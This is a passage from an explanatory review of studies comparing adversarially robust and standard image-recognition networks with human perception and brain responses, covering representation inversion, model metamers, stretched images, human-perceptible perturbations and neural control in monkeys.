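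## How closely robust networks match human perception

The argument for robust networks assumes that a network which ignores the changes people ignore will also use the features people use. Adversarial training penalises a network for reacting to tiny changes, but not for ignoring something people plainly see, unless the network needs it to tell the classes apart. Maximising a unit's activation is a poor way to find what the network misses, because gradient ascent never changes anything in the image that the unit ignores.

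Matching a response tests the assumption more directly. A program starts from noise or an unrelated photograph and changes the pixels until a whole layer responds almost as it does to a chosen photograph. If people see the same thing in both images, the differences that barely affect the layer don't matter to them either.

### Inverting a representation

Engstrom and colleagues ran this test on the second-to-last layer of their standard and robust ResNet-50s. Let R(x) be the layer's activity for image x, x₁ the starting image and x₂ the target. The search looks for the change δ that minimises

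‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

The search took 10,000 gradient steps and used no regulariser. On the standard network, the final image usually still looked like x₁. On the robust network it resembled x₂, though not exactly, whether the search began from a photograph or from noise. This also worked for targets from classes the network had never seen and for structured random patterns, so the layer holds more information than is needed to tell the nine classes apart. When the target was a weighted average of the activity for two photographs, the robust network gave a plausible picture in between, whereas averaging the pixels gives something like a double exposure.

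Engstrom and colleagues then limited the length of δ and plotted the smallest distance the search could reach from the target's activity, as a fraction of that activity's length. On the standard network, the search got close without moving far from x₁. On the robust network, it got close only when the limit was far larger than 3, the length of the perturbations used in training. Even under tight limits, some features of the target appeared in the image.

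The linear example gives a similar contrast. Suppose the target's score is higher by 1. For the standard unit, the shortest change that makes up the difference has length 0.2 and adds only 0.04 of the visible pattern. With the invisible coefficients cut from 0.05 to 0.005, the shortest change has length 0.89 and adds 0.8 of the visible pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that two images may have to look alike to produce similar activity in a robust network. The curve cannot establish this, because it measures how far the pixels move, not what the image looks like. A network whose activity changed little in response to any small change in the pixels could produce a similar curve. The reconstructed pictures are better evidence, but the researchers judged them by eye.

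### Metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, replaced this judgement with experiments on people. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A metamer for a network is a synthetic input that the network represents almost as it represents a given natural one. Feather and colleagues made and tested them as follows:

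1. Record a layer's activity for a photograph.
2. Start from white noise and change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the difference from that activity, with no penalty on unnatural images.
3. Accept the result only if the match is far closer than for random pairs of training images, by three different measures, and the network gives the image the same class as the photograph.
4. Show the image to people and ask them to choose one of 16 categories.

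Later layers depend only on the activity of the matched layer, so they match too. Feather and colleagues did not require people to find the metamer indistinguishable from the photograph. People may notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising the object, and training a network only to recognise objects does not require it to preserve those differences.

For ten networks with standard training, people recognised metamers from later layers less well, and did so at close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified them correctly. The same problem appeared in networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and two speech-recognition networks, for which people tried to identify a word from 793 possibilities.

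Adversarial training helped in all five vision networks that had it. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit. Kaur and colleagues found that networks trained on noise have aligned gradients, but they used much stronger noise, so the two findings don't conflict.

Feather and colleagues also tried penalising rough images while making metamers for a standard AlexNet. People recognised these metamers more often than those made without the penalty, but less often than metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet. This comparison is fairer than the one between a robust ResNet-50 and regularised images from GoogLeNet and VGG16, because both networks have the same design. But it covers only a simple smoothness penalty, not the stronger methods developed since.

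For every network, people still recognised late-layer metamers less often than photographs. The true gap is probably larger than the measured one, since people choosing from only 16 categories can identify even badly distorted pictures. More robust networks did not reliably have a smaller gap. Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated with how often people recognised the last layer's metamers (0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained networks differed as a group from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

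Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust. One filters out fine detail before shrinking the image, which reduces artefacts from skipped pixels. The other begins with a block modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first version's metamers much more often, and the difference was mainly in the middle layers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers recognisable.

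Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from robust versions. How well people recognised a set of metamers correlated closely with how well other networks did. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

In the linear example, making the unit less sensitive to some changes also alters which changes leave its score the same. If an image loses one unit of the visible pattern, a change of length 0.2 in the invisible patterns is enough to keep the standard unit's score the same. The robust unit needs a change ten times as long. A person would notice the exchange, and it would also change the score of a second network with different invisible coefficients.

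Passing the test proves little by itself. A network that merely copied its input would pass, since its metamers would be the original photographs.

### Very different images with the same response

Metamers stay close to the photograph in the layer being matched. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images as far away as possible that still give one unit nearly the same response. If a(x) is the activity of an earlier layer, f(x) the unit's response and x₀ the reference image, their method has two goals:

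- make ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖₂ as large as possible ("stretch")
- make |f(x) − f(x₀)| as small as possible ("squeeze")

The stretched layer can also be the pixels. An evolutionary algorithm runs the search without gradients, improving a group of 50 candidates for up to 500 rounds. Each candidate is a set of 4,096 numbers, which a generator trained on natural images turns into a picture. Tausani and colleagues mainly studied class scores, in a standard ResNet-50 and in one trained against L2 perturbations of length 3. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

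Twenty-five people saw such images for 50 milliseconds each, followed by a flash of noise, and chose one of 12 categories. Overall, they recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's, but the deeper the stretched layer, the less often they recognised the robust network's images. For the standard network, they recognised images from the deep layer more often than those from the middle layer or the pixels.

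Tausani and colleagues plot people's scores without giving the percentages, but they give figures for other networks on the same kind of task. The table shows how often six robust networks chose the right category. These networks' answers closely followed people's. The researchers also made metamers from the same photographs.

| Network | Layer matched or stretched | Metamers | Stretched images |
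|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Middle | 88.3% | 25.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Deep | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Pixels | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Middle | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Deep | 99.0% | 88.8% |

The robust network's lead on stretched images shrank from 71 points to 25. Nearly all of that change came from the standard network's improvement, as the robust network's own score fell by only about five points. When six standard networks did the classifying, the robust network's score fell further, from 84.3% to 72.1%, and the standard network overtook it at the deep layer with 77.9%. When people did the classifying, the robust network's decline was statistically clear at both steps.

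These results are compatible with readable visualisations. In the same experiment, people classified the images that most excite the robust network's class units about as accurately as real photographs, but did poorly with the standard network's images. Both networks' images came from a search through the natural-image generator, not from plain gradient ascent. Such an image shows one way to get a very high response, whereas the stretching search looks for the most extreme image that keeps the response roughly the same. For example, a "cup" unit might respond to handles and rims and ignore everything else. Maximising it from a plain grey image would produce a handle and a rim on an undisturbed background. The stretching search could fill the rest of the picture with anything that changes the earlier layer's activity, until people no longer notice the cup.

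The opposite trends may come from what each network's deep layer encodes. In a standard network, deep activity can change greatly with little visible change, so the search can stretch that layer and leave the cup recognisable. In a robust network, a large change in deep activity requires a visible change in content, so stretching the layer makes the picture less like a cup. Stretching the pixels changes the picture greatly for either network, but only the robust unit depends on the cup remaining visible.

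If so, the robust network's decline is partly a side effect of the property that makes its images readable. Tausani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the distances they measured are consistent with it. In the standard network, the search moved deep activity 2.2 times as far as the typical distance between two photographs of the same class, compared with 1.7 times in the robust network.

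Incomplete searches may also have contributed to the standard network's improvement. A larger set of runs started from random noise and used highly exciting synthetic images as references. In those runs, 87% of the searches that stretched the standard network's pixels reached the 500-round limit without meeting the target response, compared with 6% of those that stretched its deep layer. The result may also be specific to L2 training. In a test without human participants, which used images from a ResNet-50 trained with L∞ perturbations, other L∞-trained networks recognised the images as well or better when the stretched layer was deeper.

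### Perturbations that change what people see

A network may share people's sensitivities to image changes even if it has blind spots of its own. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by using a network to compute changes to a photograph and asking people what they saw. The changes had an L2 length of at most 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimated that random noise of length 30 hardly affects which object people recognise.

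People recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories. When changes to the image came from a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of their answers differed from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes of the same size from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph from the new category.

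A network adversarially trained against perturbations of length 1 was much less effective than one trained at length 3. Training at length 10 gave no further benefit, and the resulting network's perturbations disrupted people's answers somewhat less at a given length. Srinivas and colleagues described a similar rise and fall in gradient quality across three regimes of robustness.

The changes still had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network. People also chose from only nine categories, so their answers can overstate what they saw. When the method started from uniform noise instead of photographs, it steered more answers to the intended category (70%), but the images for some categories were often unconvincing.

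These changes are ten times as large as the perturbations used in training, and they can add recognisable parts of another animal. The result is therefore good evidence that a robust network's input gradients point towards changes that matter to people. It does not show that the network divides images into categories as people do, because a perturbation can change both the network's classification and a person's even if their category boundaries differ.

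*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests those boundaries with images on which pairs of robust networks disagree. The networks scored near chance on these images, at 48.6–51.3%, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted each person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time.

The search built those images to make the networks disagree, so 17 other robust networks, not used to make the images, give a fairer figure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks therefore often agree with people, but the gap is much too large to be explained by disagreement among people. According to the same study, Golan and colleagues found in 2020 that when a robust and a standard network disagreed about small, simple images, people tended to agree with the robust one.

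### Responses in the visual cortex

Brain recordings let researchers compare networks with human perception without relying on what people report. Researchers usually record responses to many photographs, then fit a weighted sum of a network's activity to predict them. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) did this using existing scans of four people, focusing on brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. Fourteen widely used networks and several robust ResNet-50s predicted the responses about equally well. Image perturbations of length 5, which people in a pilot test could not detect, sharply changed the predictions based on standard networks, while those based on robust networks were much more stable. Perturbations generated from robust networks also affected predictions based on other networks, whereas those generated from standard networks often did not.

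McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that a change people cannot see should barely affect the brain's response, but they did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed images. Recordings from monkeys cast some doubt on this. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the visual cortex were about as sensitive to small perturbations as units in deep layers of robust networks. The neurons were unexpectedly sensitive to perturbations in some directions obtained from those networks.

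Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used this sensitivity to control neural activity at chosen recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. On the first day they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses of about ten sites. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and computed changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of some sites without changing the others. They showed the monkey the altered photographs the next day.

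The changes were barely visible, but they moved activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. A site's normal range spans about four. Unintended effects were smaller by a factor of 2.6. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second fired an average of 514 times a second in response to the altered images. The network predicted larger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed, so its match with the visual cortex was far from complete.

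This experiment did not include a standard network, but images made with one can also drive brain areas. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) fitted an ordinary Inception V3 to brain scans and maximised the predicted response of whole areas, using random transformations and the Fourier basis as constraints. In each of two people, four of five areas responded most to the images made for them, although the difference was statistically significant in only three areas for one person and one for the other. Images made from one group's scans also drove several of the same areas in other people. As with visualisations of artificial units, constraints on the image can partly make up for the network not being robust.

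"Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization" cites a 2026 study by Prince, Wang and colleagues that compared robust and standard networks in the same experiment. Images from the robust networks controlled neural activity more strongly. Stronger control does not necessarily mean that a network is insensitive to the same image changes as the brain. Feather and colleagues tested whether the vision networks that scored higher on standard tests of predicting neural responses also produced metamers that people recognised more easily. They found no significant correlation in any of the four visual areas after correcting for multiple comparisons.
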